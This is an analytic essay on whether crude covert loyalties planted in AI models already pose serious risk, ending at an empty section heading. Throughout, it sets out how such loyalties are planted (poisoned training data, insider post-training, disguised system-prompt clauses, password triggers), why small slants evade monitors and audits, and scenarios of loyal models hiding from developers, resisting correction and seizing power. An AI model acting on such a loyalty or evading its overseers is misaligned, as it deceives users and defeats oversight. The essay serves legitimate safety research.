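# Whether crude covert loyalties in AI models already pose serious risk

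## What a covert loyalty is and what makes one crude

A covert loyalty, or secret loyalty, is an artificial intelligence (AI) model's disposition to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state, which someone has intentionally put into the model without disclosing it. Researchers call the beneficiary the principal. Most of these models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to produce text by training on text. Businesses and governments increasingly run the same models as agents, which write software, search files and complete office tasks with little supervision. One model may serve millions of people at once, so someone who could bias its answers would affect far more decisions than any single corrupt adviser could.

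A crude covert loyalty is a fixed bias, usually in a narrow domain, that does harm through repetition across a very large number of uses. A model with such a loyalty does not plan on its principal's behalf, hide what it is doing or choose when to act. Much of the writing on the subject places the danger in the future, when models can do these things. Whether crude loyalties already pose a serious risk is mostly a question of evidence, but the answer depends partly on definitions, since researchers in this young field define "loyalty" and "backdoor" in slightly different ways.

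### Loyalty, slant and backdoor

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, describe a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Forethought, a research organisation, adds in its short summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally. These conditions exclude overt loyalties, such as when a company openly states that its assistant prefers the company's own products. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to address those. The conditions also exclude accidental loyalties. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* gives the example of a badly designed training reward that unintentionally leaves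 a model loyal to the developer's chief executive.

Intention is the hardest part for outsiders to establish. They can measure a slant, which is an average difference in a model's output that favours or disfavours some party, whatever its cause. A covert loyalty produces a slant, but so can lopsided training text or a national censorship law. The effect on users may be identical in each case, so evidence about the harm of slants is also relevant to loyalties. However, the existence of a slant is only weak evidence that someone planted it.

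Banerjee's *Secretly Loyal AIs* uses a stricter definition, which requires the model to conceal its loyalty from detection, for example by being immune to behavioural tests and to interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). Under that definition, a bias that a patient tester could find is not a secret loyalty, and the claim that only capable models can be dangerously loyal in secret is almost true by definition. If a loyalty counts as secret whenever nobody has disclosed it, the claim can be tested against evidence.

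The word "backdoor" causes similar trouble. It usually means a trained link between a trigger in the input and a fixed unwanted output. For example, a model might write insecure code whenever a certain string of characters appears. Kwon, in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, treats loyalty as the inverse case, in which the attacker specifies a goal ("advance X's interests") rather than a behaviour and leaves the model to work out what serves it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, instead describe a spectrum that runs from fixed-trigger backdoors through narrow loyalties to general ones, and in their online summary they call a secret loyalty a specific kind of backdoor. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a backdoor that happens to benefit an identifiable principal is the most rigid kind of loyalty.

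### Where a loyalty can enter

Developers build a language model in two main stages, pre-training and post-training, and a loyalty can enter during either stage or later through the system prompt. In pre-training, the model trains on a huge amount of text, much of it from the public internet. A training program adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model predicts the next piece of text well. In post-training, developers use smaller sets of example conversations and ratings of the model's answers to turn this text predictor into an assistant with a certain manner and certain rules. Whoever then runs the model usually adds a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the software places before every conversation and users normally do not see.

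The routes differ in who can use them and how reliably they work. An outsider can tamper with pre-training by publishing text online and waiting for a developer to collect it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). But the outsider cannot control whether the text gets through the developer's filters or has the intended effect, and they describe the approach as "spray and pray". Tampering with post-training usually takes an insider, who can study the filters and write examples that pass them. But where developers train on user feedback, a coordinated group of outsiders could provoke slanted answers and then rate them highly. Putting a loyalty clause in a system prompt requires no training. *Secretly Loyal AIs* describes a plainly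 worded clause as implausible, presumably because anyone who opened the file could read it, and a disguised one as much more likely.

Any of these routes can lead to either a crude loyalty or a sophisticated one. Banerjee and Aarne note that the same poisoning technique might produce a simple bias in a current model and scheming in a more capable successor. The outcome depends on what the model can do with the disposition it acquires.

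### Two axes

Kwon and colleagues sort secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty is active. At the low end, a single trigger defined by the attacker activates it. At the high end, in Forethought's summary, the model continuously assesses its context. Action breadth is how far the model chooses its own actions for the principal, rather than carrying out one the attacker fixed in advance. Four invented cases show how the two can vary independently.

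| Invented model | When the loyalty shows | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing assistant | Only when a user compares suppliers of office computers | Recommends one supplier somewhat more often than the offers justify |
| General chatbot | Whenever a certain government comes up, in any kind of task | Describes that government's conduct more mildly than it would another's |
| Office agent | Only after a certain phrase arrives in an email | Works for the sender from then on, by whatever means its access allows |
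| Full loyalist | Potentially in every task, since the model looks everywhere for ways to help its principal | Picks the action that would help most, and holds back when exposure seems likely |

The purchasing assistant and the chatbot are crude because each has only one habit, set off by a topic, and neither plans, judges risks or chooses when to act. The office agent has a trigger as simple as any backdoor's, but it needs judgement once triggered. The full loyalist needs judgement throughout. According to Kwon, such a model must be able to represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, notice opportunities, weigh the chance of detection, and select an action that fits the context. In a later piece, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee is most concerned about loyalties at the high end of either axis.

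Forethought's description of the high end of the first axis, activation, combines breadth with judgement, but the chatbot shows that these are separate properties. Its loyalty is active across a wide range of tasks, yet the model only reacts to a name and assesses nothing. Judgement is the property that matters for the question of crude loyalties, because a very broad bias can still involve no strategy.

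The measurable part of Lamerton and Roger's definition fits crude loyalties well. They define a narrow secret loyalty as an objective encoded in a language model, and then describe it as a shift in probabilities that depends on an activation condition. When the condition is present, the altered model is measurably more likely than the original to produce outputs that favour the principal; otherwise the two models behave alike. (They also require that the loyalty predate deployment, that the model not reveal it, and that it do harm when active.) A tester can measure this shift from outputs without settling whether the model has a goal, as the word "objective" suggests it does. For the purchasing assistant, the condition is a question about office computers, and the altered model might recommend the favoured supplier in 55 of 100 evenly matched comparisons, compared with 50 for the original.

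Researchers have built models with loyalties of this kind. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that AuditBench, a collection of models used to test methods of finding hidden behaviour, includes one with a documented tendency to subtly favour Russian geopolitical interests in policy analysis. Researchers call such a deliberately altered model a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

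"Crude" describes the strategy, so even a very skilful model can have a crude loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne open with a fictional scenario set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence operatives poison the training data of a popular coding agent. The agent then inserts subtle security flaws whenever it detects signs of an American software project, at a rate low enough to pass for ordinary error. Writing such flaws takes considerable programming ability, but the model does no scheming of its own. The operatives chose the target, the behaviour and the rate in advance, and they decide when to exploit the flaws.

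### Two ways of staying hidden

A model may conceal a loyalty by reasoning about when to act on it. It recognises when it is being tested, behaves well during the test, and acts on the loyalty only where it expects nobody to look. This requires a capable model, and the reasoning gives defenders something to search for. Kwon points out that a model that considers helping its principal and decides against it has still deliberated, which may leave traces. Banerjee compares a model whose written reasoning is constantly reviewed to a human sleeper agent permanently attached to a brain scanner, with a team watching for suspicious thoughts.

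A loyalty can instead stay hidden because each instance is too small or too ordinary to notice. A purchasing manager who receives one recommendation for one reputable supplier has no reason to be suspicious, since an honest model might have given the same answer. The text contains no lie and has no plan behind it. The loyalty exists only as a difference between averages, which people can see only by collecting and comparing many answers. A loyalty confined to one topic can be even harder to find, because it never appears in a test that omits that topic. Staying hidden in these ways does not depend on the model's intelligence.

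Even a flat denial need not be strategic. *Did you lie?* (2026) surveys the altered models that researchers use to test lie detectors, some of which were trained specifically not to confess. It concludes that conditioned behaviour is currently hard to rule out as an explanation for open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) that do not write out their reasoning. Such a model may say that it has no hidden loyalty because training rewarded that answer, without concealing any belief.

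The two ways of hiding call for different defences. A monitor is a system, usually another AI model, that checks individual outputs, actions or pieces of reasoning for signs of misconduct. It may catch a model that writes down a plan to deceive, but it has little evidence to detect when each output is acceptable on its own. People also see very little of what monitors check. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, calculate from Anthropic's own reports that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and that staff read about 50 of them.

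An audit is a planned investigation of a model for hidden behaviour, before or after release. It is better suited to the second problem because auditors can compare the model's responses to different inputs. The basic tool is the matched control, a test input identical to another except for the one feature under study. For example, an auditor might present the same two offers with the suppliers' names exchanged. Banerjee and Aarne have this kind of testing in mind when they rank systematic ideological bias as the least concerning way of subverting a model. They argue that such a bias shows up consistently, so evaluators can detect it just by questioning the model repeatedly on politically sensitive topics.

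That argument is sound for a strong bias on a topic that evaluators think to test. It is weaker for the purchasing assistant, whose topic nobody lists as politically sensitive. Laboratory examples also tend to be easier to detect. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours* accepted a model organism only if it showed its trait on more than half of the prompts meant to elicit it, and if the lower confidence bound on its increase over an unaltered model exceeded 20 percentage points. Those conditions are sensible for an experiment, but they would exclude a shift from 50 to 55 in 100. Lamerton and Roger found that audits almost always failed to detect their small loyal models unless the auditor already knew the principal.

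### Serious harm, catastrophic harm and present harm

Discussions of this risk often merge three questions: whether a crude loyalty can do serious harm, whether it can do catastrophic harm, and whether either is happening now.

Serious harm is large damage to many people or to an important institution that a society can still detect, stop and recover from, perhaps at great expense. Examples would be insecure software across a whole industry or years of public contracts steered to the wrong firm. Catastrophic harm is beyond ordinary repair. The standard example in this literature is a seizure of power, in which the principal uses loyal systems to take control of a state and keep it. Pistillo and colleagues draw a similar boundary for a related problem, the loss of human control over AI, where they set apart events that cause great damage or suffering but that people can still contain.

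The best-known claims about capability concern catastrophic harm. In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, Davidson (2026) believes that data poisoning attacks could be catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, and he describes a loyalty that a model pursues all the time with its full strategic awareness. Banerjee's conditions also concern catastrophic harm, but he concludes that secret loyalties "will become a serious risk, probably within a few years", which suggests that they are not a serious risk yet. His argument does not establish that, because we can infer little about the capability needed to corrupt procurement from the capability needed for a coup. Banerjee and Aarne grant that a widely used model with a political bias "could be quite harmful", but they rank it low because they expect evaluators to find it.

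A model that doesn't scheme could still cause a catastrophe. In their invented 2028 story, a coding agent with a fixed habit gives a foreign state access to American financial, military and industrial systems without planning anything. The story relies on the generous assumptions that AI writes about 95 per cent of new code at the top technology companies and that nobody discovers the flaw for nine months.

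Showing that any of this is happening now, not just that it is possible, would require a widely used model, a slant large enough to affect what people do, and evidence that somebody put it there on purpose. Kwon and colleagues cite two facts that come close. Researchers have trained secret loyalties into open-weight models, which shows that doing so is feasible, and a deployed chatbot, xAI's Grok, consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The Grok case involved a real product and an identifiable beneficiary, but the behaviour alone does not show whether anyone intended it.

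## The argument that only capable models are dangerous covert agents

Several researchers expect the gravest danger from covert loyalties to begin when models can win real power for a principal, such as control of a country. A habit of recommending one supplier would not be enough. The model would have to understand what its principal wants, hide its allegiance from its developers for months or years, and hold a position from which it could act decisively. These researchers doubt that current models can do all of this.

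### Three conditions and three thresholds

In May 2026, Banerjee listed three conditions that must hold at once for a secret loyalty to be both trainable and capable of catastrophic harm.

The loyalty condition is that the principal can train the model to be loyal in the intended way. A model might be too weak to understand the principal's goal, although Banerjee expects that models have passed this point or soon will. The model might also misgeneralise, learning something other than what the attacker meant to teach. Banerjee imagines an attacker who wants Claude to nudge conversations about the Korean peninsula towards the North Korean government's view, but instead gets a model that supports authoritarian governments everywhere, which would soon be noticed. Experiments on emergent misalignment give this worry some support, since models trained only on insecure code endorsed violence and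 the enslavement of humans. Banerjee nonetheless finds little evidence that misgeneralisation will stop attackers, because in two recent experiments the implanted loyalties stayed within their intended bounds.

The concealment condition is that the model can hide its loyalty from its developers and other legitimate overseers. Human sleeper agents manage this because they can think in private and talk to their handlers through unmonitored channels. Developers can deny a model both advantages by reading its written reasoning and controlling its communications. Banerjee considers concealment the least certain of his conditions, but he doubts that these measures will remain an obstacle as models become more capable.

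Finally, the capability-and-affordance condition is that the model is capable enough, and deployed in the right places, to advance the principal's goals. Banerjee names three thresholds and thinks crossing any one of them would probably be enough. The first is automated AI research, where a model trains its own successors and can pass its loyalty on to them. The second, which he calls speculative, is superhuman persuasion, which would let a model convince its overseers that no loyalty exists. The third is control of robots or other physical systems, which he thinks may take a long time. He worries most about automated research because he expects it soonest.

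If Banerjee is right, a loyal model does best by behaving well until it has enough leverage to entrench its principal. He expects attackers to wait too, planting a loyalty only once AI systems can do the research, partly because they will need those systems' help with the training. The loyalty must also survive later training. If an attacker plants it in month nine of a year-long training run, the remaining three months of legitimate training could remove it, unless the model has also learned to resist correction.

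### The route through successor models

In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a rough research note published in January 2026, Davidson describes how automated research could lead to a seizure of power. Data poisoning means tampering with a model's training data. He is most concerned about three such attacks once AI systems reach expert level in AI research, the threshold he sets for catastrophe.

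In one attack, a model always pursues its principal's interests. Once AI does nearly all of a company's research, the model tampers with the development of later models so that they share its loyalty. Eventually all of the company's superintelligent systems are loyal, and they take power. In another attack, the model behaves normally until it reads a password. An insider puts the password into the company's code or a system prompt, and each copy that reads it passes it on to the copies it works with. In the third, the password only switches off the model's safety rules, and the model then obeys an insider's instructions to help plant a loyalty in future models.

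The safety-rules attack doesn't require loyal reasoning from the model, because a person supplies the strategy. Its trigger and effect are as simple as those of any backdoor. Davidson finds it a lot less worrying than the other two attacks, though it may be much harder to defend against. It still depends on capability, because the insider needs a model with the skill and access of an AI researcher.

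Kwon explains in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* why these scenarios involve successor models. A model compromised today will probably be out of service by the time AI systems hold substantial power, so an attacker aiming for that time almost always needs the loyalty to carry over to later models. Kwon sees this as an opportunity for defenders, because a loyal model can favour its principal in countless ways but can reach its successors only through a few routes, such as the training data, the stored weights, and the prompts and rules that shape later models' behaviour. Kwon leaves aside cases in which a single, extremely capable model seizes power directly, reasoning that attackers will most plausibly plant loyalties before models reach that level.

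### How close AI research is to automation

By Davidson's and Banerjee's reasoning, the timing of the danger depends largely on how far AI companies have automated their own research. Most of the public evidence on this comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which measure progress differently.

OpenAI reported that, as of mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Pistillo and colleagues give OpenAI's figure for November as 5.7. Both figures measure running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 hours of agents running, often several at once, for each eight-hour human day. The figure does not mean that one agent did three days of research alone. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also said that by its own metrics it had built an "automated research intern", a system that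 carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Pistillo and colleagues collect Anthropic's figures on the share of its work that Claude does. Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase. It "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent six months earlier. "Leads" means that agents complete most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve. Anthropic says that Claude does not work fully autonomously on any part of the research the company measured. Decision-making is the least automated part, since people still set the broad directions and make the consequential decisions about whether to go ahead. The companies expect AI to develop its own successors, with no human involved, between 2027 and 2028.

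The companies report all of these figures themselves, voluntarily and without a common standard. Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. In May, the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had relied on in an earlier risk report, and concluded that its results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of problems such as sample size and how the questions were framed.

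METR later carried out the main outside check on Anthropic's progress. For about 11 weeks between August and October, it examined the company's internal data and interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's broader estimate was a doubling, with a range of 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR's team also had some internal disagreements, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development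 amid slowdown calls*.

AI development can speed up without being automated. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The public evidence therefore suggests that AI had not reached Davidson's threshold by November 2026. It also suggests that the threshold may be only a year or two away if the companies' expectations are right, so even someone who fully accepts the capability argument has little reason to be relaxed about the risk.

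### What a crude loyalty does without

Most of the premises, however, concern only catastrophe. They describe what it would take to seize power, and a principal with smaller aims can do without much of that. This is clearest if we apply Kwon's list of what a full loyalty demands of a model to the invented purchasing assistant, which slightly favours one supplier.

| What a full loyalist must do | How the purchasing assistant manages without it |
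|---|---|
| Represent who the principal is and what the principal wants | The attacker chose the supplier, and the model needs only to recognise its name |
| Notice openings to help | Users provide them whenever they ask for a comparison |
| Weigh the risk of detection | The attacker decided before training how strong the bias should be |
| Choose an action that fits the situation | The action is always a recommendation |
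| Pass the loyalty on to successor models | The attacker plants it again, or settles for the life of one model |

The attacker still has to exercise judgement in the right-hand column, but only once and in advance. The resulting bias is fixed and cannot adjust when circumstances change. If the supplier leaves the computer business, the assistant will keep recommending its computers. A full loyalist could keep up with its principal's wishes, although *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* notes that it would probably need continuing contact with the principal. It would then need some way to recognise the principal, and defenders could exploit that by impersonating the principal and watching how the model responds. This test does not work on the purchasing assistant, because its bias does not depend on messages from a principal.

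The loyalty condition is also easier to meet. Kwon expects that teaching a model a general goal takes considerably more poisoned data than teaching it to link a cue to a response, and that the extra data gives filters more chances to catch the attack. How much more data is needed is an open question. Kwon discusses an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which Draganov and colleagues prompted one model to love the United Kingdom, collected its answers to general questions, removed every overt reference to the country, and trained other models on what remained. Those models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, acquired pro-British sentiment. Kwon rightly says that there is a large gap between naming Britain as a favourite country and reasoning covertly about how to advance British interests. But an attacker who wants only a favourable slant doesn't need the model to reason covertly. This attacker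 still risks misgeneralisation, since a slant that spreads into open praise of the principal would attract attention.

The gap may also be narrower than Kwon thinks. One commenter on Kwon's article argued that a developer could tell a model in its prompt that it was secretly loyal to the Chinese Communist Party and should act whenever someone unexpectedly mentioned bluebells. The model would already have the knowledge it needed about the party, its aims and how a loyal agent behaves. Kwon accepted this but replied that poisoned data must still give the model a lasting disposition to act on that knowledge, which is harder. The commenter answered that models train on a vast amount of writing by advertisers, propagandists and others who subtly favour a side, and predicted that a small amount of further training would bring out the same behaviour. Neither offered an experiment that settles the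 matter. If the commenter is right, sophisticated loyalties are closer than the capability argument implies, and crude ones are even easier to create.

Banerjee's concealment condition assumes that the model does the hiding. But an attacker only needs the loyalty to go undetected, and a small bias in ordinary-looking answers can go undetected without any effort by the model. Davidson wrote in January that black-box audits, which test a model only through its answers, could probably catch a secret loyalty in a current model, and that this could change as models become better at keeping secrets. However, such audits mostly failed against the small models that Lamerton and Roger built, which suggests that a loyalty can escape them even if the model has no skill at keeping secrets. Examining a model's internal workings may not help much either. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* notes that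 narrow loyalties built on direct statistical associations may leave a fainter trace.

Capability and affordance are separate requirements, although Banerjee combines them in one condition. To act on a crude loyalty, a model needs little capability beyond what its ordinary work demands, but it must be deployed where it can influence important decisions or systems. Models are already deployed in many such places. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, they serve millions of military personnel on classified networks, support military targeting, and write and review large amounts of software in commercial use. People in important institutions therefore already ask models for help with decisions that a bias could affect, although these deployments don't give a model the means to seize power on its own.

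Banerjee's advice to wait also doesn't suit a supplier that wants more orders. The supplier gains nothing by waiting for automated AI research, and it loses sales every month. Waiting makes more sense for an attacker who hopes to take over a state, who has good reason to avoid early exposure because a failed attempt could ruin the only opportunity.

### An advantage that lasts without successors

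Kwon's claim that a loyalty must almost always pass from one model to the next applies to attackers targeting a future in which AI systems hold substantial power, because most of what they stand to gain lies in that future. A principal with modest aims, such as a supplier or a government that wants slightly better treatment, benefits every day that people use the model. A loyalty in the current model is therefore enough for it, even though developers replace their models often.

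The attacker can also renew the advantage without the model's help. Poisoned web pages may stay online, where the next developer can collect them. A clause in a system prompt carries over to the operator's next model if nobody rewrites the prompt. An insider might swap the deployed model for an altered copy or give it a different prompt. Davidson suspects that leading AI companies do not yet reliably prevent such swaps, and he thinks swapping could be much easier than sophisticated data poisoning. Each renewal gives defenders another chance to catch the attacker, so renewal is a weaker method than automatic inheritance. An attacker who wants a few years of extra sales can accept that risk more readily.

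A covert loyalty can be dangerous without making the model resist correction, though Banerjee's month-nine example might suggest otherwise. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues in which hidden behaviours persisted through safety training, and forthcoming work in which mixing poisoned data with clean data sometimes strengthened a backdoor. Later training may still remove a particular bias, but neither an attacker nor a defender can count on the outcome. Some effects also outlast the model. A public contract may run for years after the assistant that recommended the supplier is retired, and a software flaw remains until someone finds it.

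Models might even pass on a bias without anyone arranging it. In experiments on subliminal learning, a model with a preference for owls passed it to another model through sequences of numbers, provided that both came from the same base model. Phantom Transfer extended the effect to models from different families. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI agents at the leading companies already generate and filter training data for new models and supply the reward signals that shape their behaviour. A biased model doing that work could pass on its bias just by producing text in its usual way. The experiments show that this kind of transfer does not require a plan to tamper with anything, but they do not measure how often it would happen in a company's ordinary training, because the researchers deliberately used a biased model as the source and trained others on its output.

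### Whether modest advantages need a category of their own

Defenders of the capability argument can accept all of this and reply that it describes ordinary wrongdoing. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* discusses an attacker who gives a model a narrow goal, such as breaking into a particular bank account. It calls this likely but says "it's just classical misuse and doesn't need separate treatment here". The same could be said of the purchasing assistant. A supplier that secretly arranges favourable advice has probably broken some rule against fraud or hidden advertising, whether the adviser is a person or a program, and competition authorities and courts have long handled such cases. Research on secret loyalties is also a small field, and studying biased shopping advice would take time away from studying coups, which no court could undo.

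This reply has considerable merit, but it fits crude loyalties less well than it first appears to. Breaking into a bank account is a single task that ends once the money is gone, whereas a slant affects every relevant answer for as long as the model is in use. The same article lists "differential sentiment" as one form of secret loyalty, meaning that the model flatters or overrates the principal, or accepts the principal's claims too readily. A crude loyalty of this kind therefore falls within the article's subject.

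Kwon and colleagues defend the separate category on the grounds of secrecy. They argue that outside pressure may deal with an overt loyalty, but a secret one is designed to evade such oversight and so requires technical solutions. Secrecy alone doesn't fully justify the category, since embezzlers and bribed officials keep secrets too. The more important difference is who knows about the wrongdoing. A purchasing officer who takes a bribe knows it, and colleagues may notice the payments. When a thousand honest officers consult the same biased assistant, none of them has anything to confess or has received any money, so investigators who start with the officers will find nothing unusual.

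Deterrence may also work less well against crude loyalties. The article on schemer motivations argues that a would-be attacker will hold back if the expected penalty is greater than the expected gain. But it adds that a model's loyalty to someone at the developer might look like one of the many odd quirks of language models, and so would not incriminate that person. A crude loyalty offers a smaller gain than a coup, but also a smaller chance of punishment. More people might also be tempted, since the article observes that most employees at AI companies are self-interested and have some ability to interfere with training, whereas very few people want to impose an extreme ideology.

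The defenders are right that the law may not need a new offence, since a court could treat a planted bias as fraud once someone had proved it. Finding the bias is a technical problem, which is the practical reason to study it alongside other secret loyalties. Neither point settles how serious the risk is. Price-fixing, for example, has long been an offence, and cartels can still do great damage. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, robust monitoring can restrict a secretly loyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions, and a defender might reasonably count that as a success. But the effects of these actions can add up, and the total depends on how many decisions the model influences and how far it shifts each one.

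## How a small fixed bias adds up to large harm

Simple multiplication gives an estimate of the harm that a crude loyalty does in a year:

*extra harms = decisions made with the model × share that concern the target × rise in the rate of bad outcomes × share that review misses*

The target is whatever party or topic sets off the bias. The total damage is the number of extra harms multiplied by the average damage from each one. The model's intelligence affects this total only indirectly, because people use good models for more decisions.

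### A worked example

Suppose that developers use a coding model to write a million software components a year, and that the model writes worse code for one group of organisations. (All the numbers here are invented.) The group accounts for 0.1 per cent of the work, or 1,000 components. The bias raises the share of these with a security flaw from 20 to 27 per cent, or from 200 components to 270. If nobody reviews the code, all 70 extra flawed components go into use. At an average cost of $50,000 each, the damage is $3.5 million a year.

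The formula uses the rise in the flaw rate in percentage points, which here is 7. Using the relative increase of 35 per cent instead would make the estimated harm five times too large.

Across all million components, the bias raises the number of flawed ones from 200,000 to 200,070. Chance would typically move that total up or down by about 400, so nobody watching the overall flaw rate would notice. Within the disfavoured group, chance would typically move the count by only about 13, so an extra 70 would stand out to anyone who counted the group's flaws separately. Even then, an investigator could not say which of the 270 flaws the bias had caused, since 200 would have been there anyway.

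The same formula works for advice if the last term becomes the share of users who act on it. The purchasing assistant recommends the favoured supplier in 55 of 100 evenly matched comparisons instead of 50, a rise of 5 percentage points. If buyers request 200,000 such comparisons a year, the supplier features in a tenth of them, and buyers follow the advice 80 per cent of the time, the supplier gains 800 orders. At $25,000 an order, that is $20 million in sales, most of which would otherwise have gone to competitors. Buyers lose little because the offers were evenly matched, so the size of the harm depends heavily on whether competitors' losses count.

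### When one flaw or one vote decides the outcome

Average harm is a poor guide to risk when a single failure can be disastrous. Most flaws in a water company's control software may never cause trouble, but one could let an intruder shut off the supply. Suppose a system has 100 components, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that serious. The system then has a 9.5 per cent chance of containing at least one. If a bias doubles the chance for each component to 0.2 per cent, the chance for the whole system rises to 18 per cent.

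The effect is much weaker where serious flaws are already common. If 20 per cent of components had a serious flaw, a system of 100 would almost certainly contain one even without the bias. A small bias therefore adds the most danger to systems whose builders are otherwise careful. An attacker who chose the type of flaw in advance also knows what to look for, as the operatives do in Banerjee and Aarne's fictional scenario, and doesn't have to search for an ordinary mistake.

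Small shifts also matter when an outcome depends on a threshold, as in an election, where a closer contest takes a smaller shift to change the result. If one candidate leads by 505,000 votes to 495,000, the result changes if 5,001 of the leader's voters switch sides. If 300,000 of all the voters ask the same chatbot about the election, its bias has to change the votes of only 1.7 per cent of them. With a lead of 100,000 votes, it would have to change nearly 17 per cent. Experiments would have to test whether slanted answers can persuade that many people.

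Officials might use a model to help score bids for public tenders out of 100, and the model might give one firm an extra point. That point makes no difference when the firm is ten points behind, but it wins the firm the whole contract when the gap is half a point. The attacker does not have to know which tenders will be close, and the model does not have to select when to apply the bias, because a bias that applies to every tender will tip the close ones.

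### Why a shared bias differs from random error

The total harm from errors depends on both how often they occur and whether they cancel out or add up. A biased model therefore may not do less harm than the person it replaces, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

Suppose buyers make 10,000 comparisons between two equally good suppliers. If they choose at random, each supplier gets about 5,000 orders, and chance typically shifts that total by about 50. If every buyer follows a model that picks one supplier 55 per cent of the time, that supplier gets about 500 extra orders. Over a million comparisons, chance typically shifts the total by about 500 orders, while the bias adds about 50,000. The effect of chance grows with the square root of the number of decisions, while the effect of a fixed bias grows in direct proportion to that number.

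Second opinions also fail to correct shared errors. Suppose five officials each judge a case wrongly 20 per cent of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 6 per cent of cases. If all five repeat the answer of one model that is also wrong 20 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, no better than a single official.

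A shared flaw can also change the timing of failures. If 100 power companies each have an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious software failure in a given year, there will be three or fewer failures in about 98 years out of 100. If one shared flaw causes all the failures, all 100 companies fail together in one year out of 100 and none fail in the other 99. Both cases average one failure a year, but when failures are scattered, a company in trouble can get help from its neighbours.

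Economists and computer scientists call this problem algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that decision-makers who all adopt the same algorithm can make worse decisions overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than what any one of them would use alone. This can happen without any unexpected shock or malice.

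Using models from different companies restores some independence, but less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Under the usual formula for averaging correlated errors, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent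 forecasters. Spiro's models are now well out of date, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that better models may be more alike.

These figures depend on how often independent models are assumed to agree. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that any measure of excess agreement depends on the chosen baseline and on the models and questions included. Kim and colleagues' baseline assumes that every wrong answer is equally tempting, which is rarely true, so some of the agreement probably comes from questions that would mislead anyone.

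Both studies measured errors that nobody planted. A loyalty that an insider adds to one company's model will not usually appear in its competitors' models, so switching supplier protects against it much better than against mistakes that all models share. The exception is an attack through a common source, such as poisoned web pages that several developers collect.

### What happens when employers share a model

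Kim and colleagues also used real CVs and job descriptions to simulate how correlated judgements affect job applicants. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked people independently and at random, almost everyone would have had at least one interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants had none. If every firm used the same model, they would all interview the same people, and 75 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, but a planted bias would shut people out in the same way. A model that marked down graduates of one university would do so at every firm using it, and applying to more firms would not help those graduates much.

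In the same simulation, however, applicants who found jobs were more likely to get one they wanted when all firms used the same model, because the strongest candidates received several offers and could choose. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that, in markets that fit its hiring model, monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

Both findings concern the market as a whole, but a loyalty directed at a small group can seriously harm that group while barely changing the total, as the 200,070 flawed components illustrate. Measures of overall accuracy can also miss such harm. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), earlier research found that many tasks allow many equally accurate models that disagree about particular individuals. An attacker could therefore choose one that disadvantages the target, with no loss of accuracy to arouse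 suspicion.

### How many decisions the models influence

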